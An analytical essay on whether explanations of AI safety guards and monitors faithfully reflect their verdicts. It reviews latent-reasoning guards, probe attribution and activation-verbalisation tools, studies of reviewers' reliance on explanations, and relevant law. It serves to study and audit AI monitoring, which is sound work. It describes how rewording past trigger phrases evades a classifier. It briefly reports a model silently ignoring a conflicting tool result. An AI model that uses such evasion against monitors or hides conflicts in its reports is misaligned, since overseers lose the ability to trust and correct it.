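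The judge doesn't receive the guard's verdict either, so an explanation of why a message is harmless could pass even if the guard had blocked that message. Label recovery doesn't solve this problem, because it compares the recovered label with the dataset's correct label, not the guard's. So neither score shows that the explanation supports the guard's verdict, let alone that it gives the guard's reasons.

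Adding the latent states raised acceptance by 2.7 points for the smaller guard and 4.0 for the larger one. It is tempting to treat this gain as information about the decision, but there is a simpler explanation. A finished guard computes $H$ from the text, so for any target rationale $r$,

$$P(r \mid x, H(x)) = P(r \mid x).$$

A perfect decoder would predict the rationale equally well without the guard's internal states, so the states help a real decoder only by reducing the computation it has to do. This decoder has 1 billion parameters and the guards have 3 or 8 billion, so the states may simply give it a larger model's judgement of whether the exchange is harmful. That would make the explanations more acceptable even if the decoder learned nothing about what led the guard to its judgement. The gain also comes from a single training run of each version, without a reported margin of error.

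When the decoder received only latent states, the judge could usually recover the correct label from its explanations, but rejected about 41% of them for the larger guard and 62% for the smaller one. The judge could also consult the exchange, so it may have inferred some of the labels from that. Still, the most likely interpretation is that the states contain the conclusion and perhaps the general topic, and that the decoder makes up the rest. When the decoder also receives the text, it can take details from the message instead. If this interpretation is right, the specific details that an engineer would act on come mostly from the decoder's own reading of the message.

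People who checked 386 of the explanations agreed with the judge 94.8% of the time about whether they were acceptable. They applied the same criteria as the judge, so their agreement confirms that the explanations are plausible but doesn't test whether they are faithful. The judge, Qwen3.5-27B, had also prepared the texts that the decoder learned to imitate, so it might be lenient. Liu and colleagues don't treat usefulness as proof of causal faithfulness, and they intend the explanations to assist human reviewers, not to replace their judgement.

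### LR-GUARD reconstructs another model's reasoning

LR-GUARD, a guard from October 2026, keeps more structure in its latent states (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*). It learned from a slower guard called ARBITER, which writes the strongest innocent interpretation of a prompt, then the strongest harmful one, and finally a comparison of the two. For the caffeine question, ARBITER might write that the student is doing coursework, then that the student wants to poison somebody, and then weigh the two. ARBITER takes about 9.4 seconds per prompt when it handles one prompt at a time.

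LR-GUARD replaces the three texts with 32 learned tokens that don't correspond to words. Eight replace the innocent interpretation, 8 the harmful one and 16 the deliberation. The guard adds these tokens to the end of the prompt and processes everything in one pass, which gives a verdict after about 70 milliseconds. It then writes a final label and quotes any unsafe phrases, which brings the total to about half a second. If an auditor asks for reasons, a second set of trained weights reuses the stored results of that pass to write out all three texts, for a total of about 2.8 seconds.

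Islam and colleagues had one annotator compare these reconstructions with ARBITER's texts for 100 prompts, half of them safe and half unsafe. The reconstruction kept the meaning of the innocent interpretation in 89% of cases, the harmful interpretation in 95% and the deliberation in 84%. All three matched in 72%. The annotator also judged that the conclusion of the reconstructed deliberation matched LR-GUARD's verdict in 85% of cases. With 100 cases, the 95% interval for the 85% figure is roughly 77% to 91%.

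Matching ARBITER is a poor test of faithfulness because ARBITER is a different model. If LR-GUARD passes a prompt that ARBITER blocked, a reconstruction that accurately copies ARBITER's deliberation will score well even though it gives reasons against LR-GUARD's own verdict. ARBITER's texts may not be faithful to ARBITER's decisions either, and Islam and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning doesn't necessarily reflect how a model decided.

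The 85% figure is more informative because it measures how often the deliberation agrees with LR-GUARD's verdict. A deliberation that reaches a different conclusion can't be the reason for that verdict, so at most 85% of the deliberations in this sample could be faithful.

The true share could be far lower, since there are only two possible conclusions and the prompt often makes the right one obvious. In one training run, LR-GUARD wrongly flagged about 6% of the safe prompts in the same test set and missed about 13% of the unsafe ones. A separate classifier with the same error rates, whose mistakes were independent of LR-GUARD's, would agree with it on about 83% of a sample that is half safe and half unsafe. The reconstructed deliberations agreed with LR-GUARD barely more often than that, so an explainer that ignored the guard and classified each prompt itself could have produced the same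 result.

The published results can't rule this out. The reconstruction weights have access to the prompt as well as the 32 tokens, and Islam and colleagues report no version that had only the prompt. For REALGUARD, a prompt-only control accounted for nearly all of the acceptability.

### Do the latent states affect the verdict?

Islam and colleagues also tested whether the 32 tokens have any effect. They ran LR-GUARD on one prompt and, at every layer, replaced the activations at those token positions with activations from another prompt matched for length. They took replacements only from prompts that the guard had classified correctly.

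The guard's probability for the right answer generally fell when the replacement states came from a prompt with the opposite correct label, and rose on average when they came from a prompt with the same label. The states therefore influence the verdict, so an explanation that described them accurately would describe part of what the verdict is based on.

The experiment does not show that the reconstructed text describes the guard's internal states, because Islam and colleagues did not generate the text again after the swap. The same-label result suggests that the states hold something fairly general. If they mainly held reasoning about one particular prompt, states from an unrelated prompt should have lowered the guard's confidence, but its confidence rose. A shared signal such as "this is unsafe" would fit that increase better. The choice of replacements may also explain part of the increase,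 since correctly classified prompts probably have clearer states than average.

### Should the decoder be able to change the guard?

Like ThinkGuard, both decoders learn to imitate rationales that other models wrote. LR-GUARD's decoder trains on ARBITER's texts. REALGUARD's trains on rationales that GPT-4o wrote for GuardReasoner's training data, after Qwen3.5-27B cut them down to the sentences most needed to support the correct labels. None of these targets depends on how the guard being explained reached its verdict, so a decoder can score well by citing intent even when the guard reacted to the words "lethal dose".

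The two designs differ in how this training affects the guard. A network learns from gradients, which are calculated backwards from its errors and used to adjust each weight. In REALGUARD, the decoder's gradients stop at the latent states, so the decoder learns to use the states as they are, and the guard develops exactly as it would with no decoder attached.

The explanation describes a guard that nobody altered to produce it, which helps faithfulness. An operator could probably add such a decoder to a latent-reasoning guard already in service and apply it to earlier decisions. But the guard isn't trained to keep its reasons in a readable form. If its states are hard to interpret, the decoder can still lower its loss by relying on the text.

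LR-GUARD lets the gradients through to the guard, so the guard also learns to make ARBITER's texts easy to reconstruct. The guard's states probably hold more of what the auditor will read. This would improve faithfulness if the guard based its verdicts on that content, but training doesn't require that. The states could hold detailed information about intent that only the decoder uses, while the label depends on the words "lethal dose". The reconstruction would then be an unfaithful explanation of the verdict, even though it described the states accurately.

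Letting the gradients through also changes the guard, so an operator who retrained a deployed guard this way could use the decoder to explain the new guard's verdicts but not the old one's. Blocking the gradients seems the safer default for an audit, because even a decoder that fails to read the states can't change the guard it is supposed to explain. LR-GUARD's approach might be better, but showing that would require evidence that the verdict depends on the content the decoder reads.

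### Attribution for probes

A linear probe can't write an explanation, but its arithmetic is simple enough to divide up exactly. The probe's raw score is a constant plus an average over tokens, so each token position contributes

$$a_j = \frac{w^{\top}x_j}{n}$$

where $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$, $w$ is the probe's weights and $n$ is the number of tokens. These contributions and the constant add up to the score with nothing left over. Dividing an output among the parts of its input like this is called attribution.

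Each activation also carries information from earlier tokens, which creates the same difficulty as with the logged token scores discussed earlier. Suppose the student's service used a linear probe with a constant of −1.5 and the question is 20 tokens long. The table gives invented values of $w^{\top}x_j$ for the original question and for a version that says "median dose".

| Token | "lethal dose" | "median dose" |
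|---|---|---|
| "lethal" or "median" | 10.0 | −0.2 |
| "dose" | 24.0 | 4.0 |
| "rats" | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| The other 17 together | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Average over 20 tokens | 2.13 | 0.62 |
| Raw score | 0.63 | −0.88 |

Attribution assigns 1.2 points of the original score to "dose" and only 0.5 to "lethal". But replacing "lethal" lowers the score by 1.51 and changes the verdict to safe. The results differ because most of the effect of "lethal" appears at the next position, in the activation at "dose". An explanation that named "dose" as the main trigger would be correct about the positions but would mislead the student, who could have kept that word and asked about the median dose.

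Linking positions to words requires tracing the score back through the monitored model. One common method uses gradients to estimate how the score would respond to a tiny change in each word's input vector. Replacing a word is a larger change, so the estimate can be far off.

Attribution can also trace an output to recognisable features inside the model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* to investigate why Claude Opus 4.6 ignored a tool's output. They had rigged a code tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The attribution showed that a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed the feature for "ends in 92". The "ends in 91" feature came from an answer the model had worked out before calling the tool.

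An operator could apply the same technique to a probe's score instead of a model's answer. No published study seems to have checked such attributions for a safety probe against reruns. For a single appeal, they are probably most useful for choosing which words to replace, since the rerun measures the effect.

### Turning activations into text

More general tools are designed to describe any activation in words, including the activations that a probe reads. An activation oracle is a language model that takes an activation as input and answers questions about it, such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers train it on questions whose answers they already know from the text that produced the activation.

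Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built such oracles and found that simple changes in the wording of a question moved the oracles' scores by as much as 10% in either direction. The oracles also gave confident but made-up answers. When asked about a case that involved bypassing electronic locks, one answered with an unrelated theory about memorable brand names. A question also suggests what a plausible answer would be, so an auditor who asks whether the monitored model represented an intent to harm may get "yes" for that reason alone.

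Anthropic's natural language autoencoders avoid the question. As Anthropic explains, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so researchers can't check directly whether a description of it is accurate. They check whether the description is good enough to rebuild the activation. One copy of the model turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and another turns the text back into an activation $\hat{h}$. Training reduces the average of

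$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2.$$

The finished systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, but a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that every claim in the explanation is true. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Claims were more often right when they concerned general themes rather than details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. The researchers could check only claims about the input text, not claims about the model's reasoning.

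This pattern of errors is a problem for explaining fast monitors, because a probe may react to details such as a trigger word or the form of a sentence. An accurate description such as "a question about toxic doses" would fit both "lethal dose" and "median dose", although only one of those phrases caused the block.

On average, deleting a true claim from an explanation damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but an average is a weak check on any single claim. Editing the explanation tests it more directly. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", and the explanation of its activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the explanation to describe a mouse, rebuilt the activation from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

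A similar check would work for a probe, although nobody seems to have published one. A linear probe responds to a single direction in the activations, and that direction could lie in the 20% to 40% of the variance that the text fails to capture. The operator can find out by applying the probe to the rebuilt activation:

$$\text{score lost} = w^{\top}h - w^{\top}\hat{h}.$$

If most of the score disappears, the text has left out what the probe used, even if it sounds sensible. If the score survives, the operator can delete one claim at a time from the text, rebuild the activation and see which deletion lowers the score. For this to work, the probe would have to read the same layer as the autoencoder, at the same scale. Length is another limit, because each explanation describes the activation at one token and can run to nearly 500 tokens. Covering a 2,000-token exchange could therefore take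 close to a million tokens.

Some newer tools don't produce sentences. The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as a preliminary result, applies one fixed linear map at each layer to show which concepts a model is representing there. Because no language model writes the output, there is less room for invented detail. But the output doesn't explain how the concepts led to a verdict, so someone still has to supply that explanation.

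### Whose knowledge ends up in the description?

A language model that describes another model's activations has plenty of knowledge of its own. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) asked whether such descriptions contain anything that a reader of the input couldn't have supplied. They tested LIT, an early kind of activation oracle, and Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a model without special training.

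The first test used questions that earlier studies had used to show that these methods work, such as which currency a country uses. On Llama-3.1-8B, LIT answered 64% correctly and Patchscopes 38%. The same model given only the text, without activations, also scored 64%. On a second model, Ministral-8B, the text-only version did better than both methods. High scores on these questions are therefore not evidence that a method reads anything beyond the input.

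Li and colleagues then made up people with attributes such as a country of origin and a favourite food, and trained a target model on these facts, which the describing model didn't know. LIT and Patchscopes scored zero on all six attributes when reading the target's activations. After the researchers taught the describing model the same kind of facts, LIT averaged about 24%.

The most damaging result came from the reverse arrangement, in which only the describing model had the facts. A faithful description of the target would have contained none of them, but LIT still got about 27% right on average, which was no worse than when the target had them. Lucky guesses explain part of its accuracy in both arrangements, because each attribute had at most ten possible values.

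These experiments used small models and tools that predate Anthropic's autoencoders. The activations may also have encoded the invented facts only weakly, since a simple classifier trained to extract them got just 18% to 38% right. Even so, an audit decoder has much the same problem as LIT. It has learned from its own training why a question about lethal doses might be dangerous, so it can give that reason whether or not the guard's states contain it.

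The experiment also suggests a test for guards. A tester could train the guard to block every message that mentions a made-up product, and never show the decoder that rule. If the decoder then explains a block by naming the product as forbidden, it must have got that information from the guard's internal states. As another control, Li and colleagues propose picking inputs on which the two models give different answers and checking whether the activations change the describing model's answer. For a guard, these would be messages that the decoder would label differently if it judged from the text alone.

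Anthropic used its autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the explanations for general themes and suggest treating them as hypotheses to confirm by other methods. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey argues that work on monitoring techniques that inspect activations has become more urgent, because models' written reasoning may in future reveal less about how they reach their answers. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If reasoning monitors change in the same way, their written reasons will cover less of what led to their verdicts, and auditors will depend more on the monitors' internal states.

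### The missing test: swapping states and regenerating the explanation

Islam and colleagues measured the verdict after swapping latent states, while Liu and colleagues measured the explanation after removing latent states. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that combines the two by giving a guard the latent states from another message and checking whether its verdict and explanation change together.

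The tester runs the guard on message A and records its verdict and explanation, then replaces the guard's latent states with those from message B, leaving the text of A in place. The guard gives a new verdict, and the decoder writes a new explanation from A's text and B's states. There are four possible outcomes.

| Verdict | Explanation | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| changes | changes to match | the explanation follows states that affect the verdict |
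| changes | stays the same | the decoder is relying on the text |
| stays the same | changes | the decoder uses something that did not decide this verdict |
| stays the same | stays the same | the swapped states had little effect on either |

The correlation $\phi$, which Siegel and colleagues use for inserted words, would measure how closely changes in the explanation track changes in the verdict over many pairs of messages. Suppose 300 of 1,000 swaps change the verdict, and the explanation switches sides in 270 of those 300 and in 70 of the other 700. Then $\phi$ is about 0.77. If the explanation switched sides equally often in both groups, $\phi$ would be zero, however convincing the explanations were.

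The tester also needs two controls. Swapping in the states from a reworded copy of A should change almost nothing. Generating an explanation twice without any swap shows how much the wording varies by chance.

If A and B have opposite verdicts, a high $\phi$ shows only that the explanation follows the verdict. The states might encode only "unsafe", and the decoder might use that and the text to compose reasons. To test whether the states also encode the reasons, A and B must be messages that the guard blocks for different reasons, such as the caffeine question and a request for a program that steals passwords.

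With the password request's states in place, the guard should still block the caffeine question. Before the swap, replacing "lethal dose" with "median dose" changed the verdict. If the states hold the grounds for a block, the same replacement should now have less effect, because the password request's states still favour a block. A faithful explanation would then put less weight on the dose. If the decoder still cites "lethal dose" after the verdict has stopped depending on it, the decoder is taking its reasons from the message.

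Neither guard would need retraining for this. Making 1,000 swaps in the 8-billion-parameter REALGUARD, with explanations before and after, would take about ten minutes at the speeds Liu and colleagues report. Islam and colleagues have already made the swaps in LR-GUARD and would only have to rerun the reconstruction step on the altered states.

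## What happens when people rely on an explanation that is not faithful?

Until somebody runs tests like these on deployed guards, readers must act on explanations without knowing whether they are faithful. The harm from an unfaithful explanation depends on the reader's job. One example is the explanation that the student's caffeine question "showed intent to cause harm", when the small classifier had reacted to the words "lethal dose".

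### One wrong reason, three readers

An engineer who believes the explanation will try to train the classifier to recognize innocent intent. Suppose the engineer adds 200 harmless messages in which people say why they need the information. In the naive Bayes example, "lethal dose" appeared in 400 unsafe messages and 4 safe ones, a ratio of 100 to 1. The new messages don't contain the phrase, so the ratio stays the same and the classifier blocks the student again. Adding 200 harmless messages that do contain "lethal dose" would have cut the ratio to 400 to 204, or about 2 to 1.

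The wrong repair can also appear to work. If the engineer tests it on more messages with innocent purposes, most will pass because they don't contain "lethal dose".

The student appeals, insists that the question was coursework, and attaches the lab handout. A sympathetic reviewer may lift the block. But the student has learned to state a purpose, so the next question begins "For my coursework". It still asks about a lethal dose, and the classifier blocks it too. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) gives a similar example, in which an explanation cites "employment stability" although the model never used it. An applicant who found a steadier job because of that explanation would be no closer to a different decision.

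The reviewer has the message, the verdict and a fluent explanation of why the verdict was right. After reading the explanation, the reviewer may simply agree and miss the reference to a table in a handout, which they might have noticed otherwise.

### Do explanations make people accept wrong verdicts?

The best-known early evidence comes from Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* They recruited 1,626 people to judge reviews of beer or books, or to answer law-school admission questions, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Adding an explanation did not raise accuracy further (88%), because explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong.

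The law-school questions showed the same pattern. The explanations there were rationalizations by design, because a researcher had written a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones. For book reviews, however, explanations improved people's performance by about 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot those mistakes themselves.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested a setup much closer to an outside explainer. One model, DeepSeek R1, answered hard science and mathematics problems, and a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the explanations afterwards. Each group had 25 participants, who had too little training to solve most of the problems. Each participant judged eight answers, half of which were wrong.

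| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasons for the answer, from the other model | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Reasons for and against, from the other model | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| The first model's own reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |

Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the differences in the last column could be due to chance. Ratings of helpfulness differed more clearly. People most often rated DeepSeek V3's one-sided reasons as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although DeepSeek V3 had no part in reaching it. They found these reasons helpful in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning that the first model had actually written.

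*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment, in which 450 people in Germany went through a simulated social media feed and had to report illegal posts under the right legal provision. One group of 150 saw a single suggested provision with a short rationale. Another 150 saw arguments for and against several provisions, and the rest had no help. Each assisted person saw two illegal posts, and the researchers made the AI wrong about one of them.

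When the AI was right, 86.7% of people with the single suggestion chose correctly, compared with 82.0% of those who saw both sides. When it was wrong, the figures were 46.0% and 74.0%. The AI's mistakes therefore lowered accuracy by about 41 percentage points in the first group and 8 in the second, although the arguments shown to the second group also favoured the wrong provision. People who saw both sides took longer, with a median of 236 seconds per decision instead of 204.

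The single-suggestion version also highlighted the suggested provision on the screen, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the rationale. People were misled most by wrong suggestions that were legally close to the right answer, and least by irrelevant ones. The mistakes of a capable explainer working from the policy will usually be close to the right answer.

These participants were ordinary users. The closest study to professional safety review is probably Microsoft's test of its own product, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). In it, 167 security analysts each sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw an AI agent's verdicts and brief justifications. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some by reversing verdicts and swapping justifications. For example, a malicious email impersonating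 Microsoft 365 came with the justification for a genuine Microsoft 365 email.

When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of a control group that worked without the agent. These analysts were professionals who had been told how often the agent erred, and the reasons they read were for a different email. The reasons may account for only part of the gap, because these analysts also saw the agent's verdicts and got the emails it had called malicious first, while the control group got emails in random order. Bono used a third group, which got the agent's order without its verdicts or reasons, to separate the effect of the order on productivity, but the figures for missed attacks don't include that group.

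Each queue held 19 emails that the agent correctly called harmless. Analysts who saw its verdicts judged 86% of these emails harmless, compared with 65% for the control group. Seeing the verdicts therefore prevented about four false alarms per queue but led to 0.29 more missed attacks. Going along with the agent was still a good policy unless one missed attack did more harm than about 14 false alarms. Missing an ordinary phishing email might not do that much harm, but missing a request about biological weapons almost certainly would.

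On emails the agent wrongly called malicious, the equivalent of wrongful blocks, 54% of analysts with the agent made the same mistake, compared with 48% of the control group. The difference isn't significant, but each analyst saw only one such email, and the data can't rule out an effect as large as 25 percentage points. It is still unclear whether explanations lead reviewers to uphold wrongful blocks.

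An explanation can also weaken a review without changing its outcome. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations did not significantly change how often people accepted the AI's advice, but eye tracking showed that people looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding about. The researchers suggest that reading the explanation replaced checking the plan. Similarly, someone reviewing an appeal might spend more time on the explanation than on the message itself.

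All of these experiments concern wrong verdicts. None gave people a faithful and an unfaithful explanation of the same verdict to see which they would act on. Some evidence suggests people wouldn't notice the difference. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw one explanation at a time rated unfaithful ones as no less trustworthy than genuine ones. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), false explanations reduced trust when people ranked several responses side by side, but reviewers of a blocked message normally see only one explanation.

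### What the law requires

Some laws already require the stated reasons for a decision to be the real ones. US lenders who refuse credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to ask for them. According to a US government notice on GovInfo, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Giving a sensible reason that the scoring model never used would break this rule.

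In 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued guidance applying the rule to AI. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023) reported that lenders using complex models often can't rely on the checklist of reasons in the official sample forms. An explainer that picks the best-fitting harm category from a safety policy relies on a similar checklist.

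Creditors must still give specific reasons. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), a guide for examiners dated July 2026, restates this duty, and the agency's April 2026 amendments concerned other parts of the regulation. However, Consumer Finance Monitor (2025) reports examiners' complaint that creditors frequently fail to give accurate or sufficiently specific reasons. The rule binds only creditors, so it is only a comparison for AI safety monitors.

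European data protection law goes further. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, C-203/22), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The assessment company told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight.

The court held that she was entitled to more. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm would not be enough. Telling her how much different data would have changed the result could be appropriate. An operator learns something similar by editing a message and rerunning the monitor.

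This right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation. It covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects. One blocked chat message probably wouldn't qualify. An automatic ban from an account someone needs for work might, especially if no person reviewed it, but the ruling doesn't cover such a case.

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies most directly to content moderation. The Act has applied in full since February 2024. Article 17 covers hosting services, which store content at their users' request. A service that removes a post or suspends an account because of a user's illegal or rule-breaking content must normally send that user a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts and circumstances the service relied on, disclose any use of automated means, and explain why the content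 breaks the law or the service's terms.

A language model that reads the post and the policy can write the last part well, but it can't supply the facts the service relied on unless the operator recorded them. This is a practical concern because, as Sekwenz and colleagues note, language models already help draft these statements.

Article 17 clearly covers a social network that uses a fast classifier to remove posts. It is much less clear that the article covers a chatbot that refuses to answer a private message, because the refused answer is not obviously content that the service stores for the user. So the chemistry student probably has no legal right to the true reason for the block, at least for now.

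### The bouncer problem

Even a person with such a right can't easily tell whether the operator has respected it. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a remote service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives another reason, such as their white shoes. A person wearing white shoes can't tell from this explanation whether the shoes were why the bouncer turned them away.

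The proof is short. Let $x_l$ be the features that a service may openly use and $x_d$ the ones it wants to hide. The service makes its decision with a classifier $C$ that uses both. It then finds a second classifier $C'$ that uses only the permitted features and gives the same verdict for this person:

$$C'(x_l) = C(x_l, x_d)$$

The service explains $C'$ and sends that explanation with the verdict. The explanation is correct for $C'$, matches the person's own data, and leads to the verdict they received. A classifier like $C'$ always exists, because with two possible verdicts, exactly half of all classifiers on the permitted features give any particular verdict on a given input. So no one can detect the substitution by testing a single verdict and its explanation.

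Le Merrer and Trédan had a dishonest provider in mind, but an honest operator with an outside explainer can also mislead people. The explainer looks for a respectable rule that would have blocked this message, such as "block messages that show intent to cause harm", and describes that rule. Although nobody has lied, the student is no better able to find out that the rule played no part in the decision than if the provider had been dishonest.

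You can show that the bouncer's explanation is unfaithful by finding someone else in white shoes whom he let in. In general, the evidence is a pair of inputs with the same permitted features but different verdicts. The student could produce such a pair by asking about the "median dose" instead. That message has the same intent but goes through, so intent can't explain the different verdicts.

Finding such a pair by chance takes many attempts. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the records of 1,000 German bank customers and treated four features, including age and sex, as forbidden. When they replaced all four with another real customer's values, the verdict changed in only 4.25% of cases. At that rate, a tester would need about 106 independent attempts for a 99% chance of finding one contradiction. Changing only the feature for sex and status altered 0.27% of verdicts,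 so a tester would need about 1,700 attempts for the same chance.

Users of an AI service are even less able to test an explanation. Someone who sends a hundred rewordings of a blocked question looks like an attacker looking for a gap in the monitor, and the operator may well suspend the account. The operator can run the same test in seconds if it kept what it needs to replay the decision.

The Austrian case suggests how an outsider might check an explanation. An expert appointed by the national court proposed that the company also disclose the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after the woman's own, so that she could compare its account with them. The EU court added that a company that considers information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. A similar arrangement would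 suit safety monitors, since an auditor could rerun the monitor on edited messages and confirm or reject the stated reason without publishing a list of phrases that evade it.

### When is a good justification enough?

One could reasonably argue that requiring explanations to be faithful is too strict. When someone appeals a human moderator's decision, the panel checks whether the post broke the rules, not what the moderator was thinking. By the same reasoning, if an explainer gives sound reasons for a block, the block was justified, whatever computation produced it.

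Some researchers recommend using explanations in roughly this way. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a shift from pursuing accuracy alone to pursuing legitimacy, in which language models give human moderators reasons to consider in hard cases. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that people should treat a model's explanations as arguments to evaluate, not as faithful accounts of its reasoning. In their medical example, the model presents the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the doctor decides.

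For a single appeal, this view is largely right. The reviewer has to decide whether the student's message broke the rules, and the message and the policy contain nearly everything needed to do that. The reviewer can check each step of the argument against both texts. If the argument holds, the student isn't entitled to have the block lifted just because the classifier reached it by reacting to two words.

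The experiments on reliance suggest that reviewers should see the case against the verdict as well as the case for it, since people went wrong most often when given one-sided reasons. They also suggest that reviewers need to make a fresh decision, because checking only whether the explanation sounds reasonable amounts to judging how well it is written.

The argument fails when the question is about the monitor. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". The engineer's wasted repair is a simple example.

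A monitor can be biased even if every block is right and every justification is sound. Suppose two groups of users each send 1,000 messages that break the rules, and the monitor catches 900 from one group and 450 from the other because it has learned how the first group writes. An auditor who reads the justifications for all 1,350 blocks will find nothing to object to. The unfairness is in the violations the monitor missed, 100 from the first group and 550 from the second, and nobody wrote justifications for those. To find the cause, the auditor needs to know what the monitor responds to.

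It is less clear whether explanations help people predict the next error. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations help with prediction on average, but that for some combinations of model and dataset they didn't help or made predictions worse. A justification based on the policy should predict a safety monitor's verdicts well when the monitor and the policy agree, which is most of the time, but the monitor's errors are the cases where they disagree.

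Someone who relies on the explanation "The user showed intent to cause harm" would expect the classifier to pass a worried owner who asks about the lethal dose of chocolate for a dog, and to block somebody who asks how much caffeine to slip into a flatmate's coffee so that he doesn't wake up. If the classifier actually reacts to the phrase "lethal dose", it would block the dog owner and could easily pass the poisoner.
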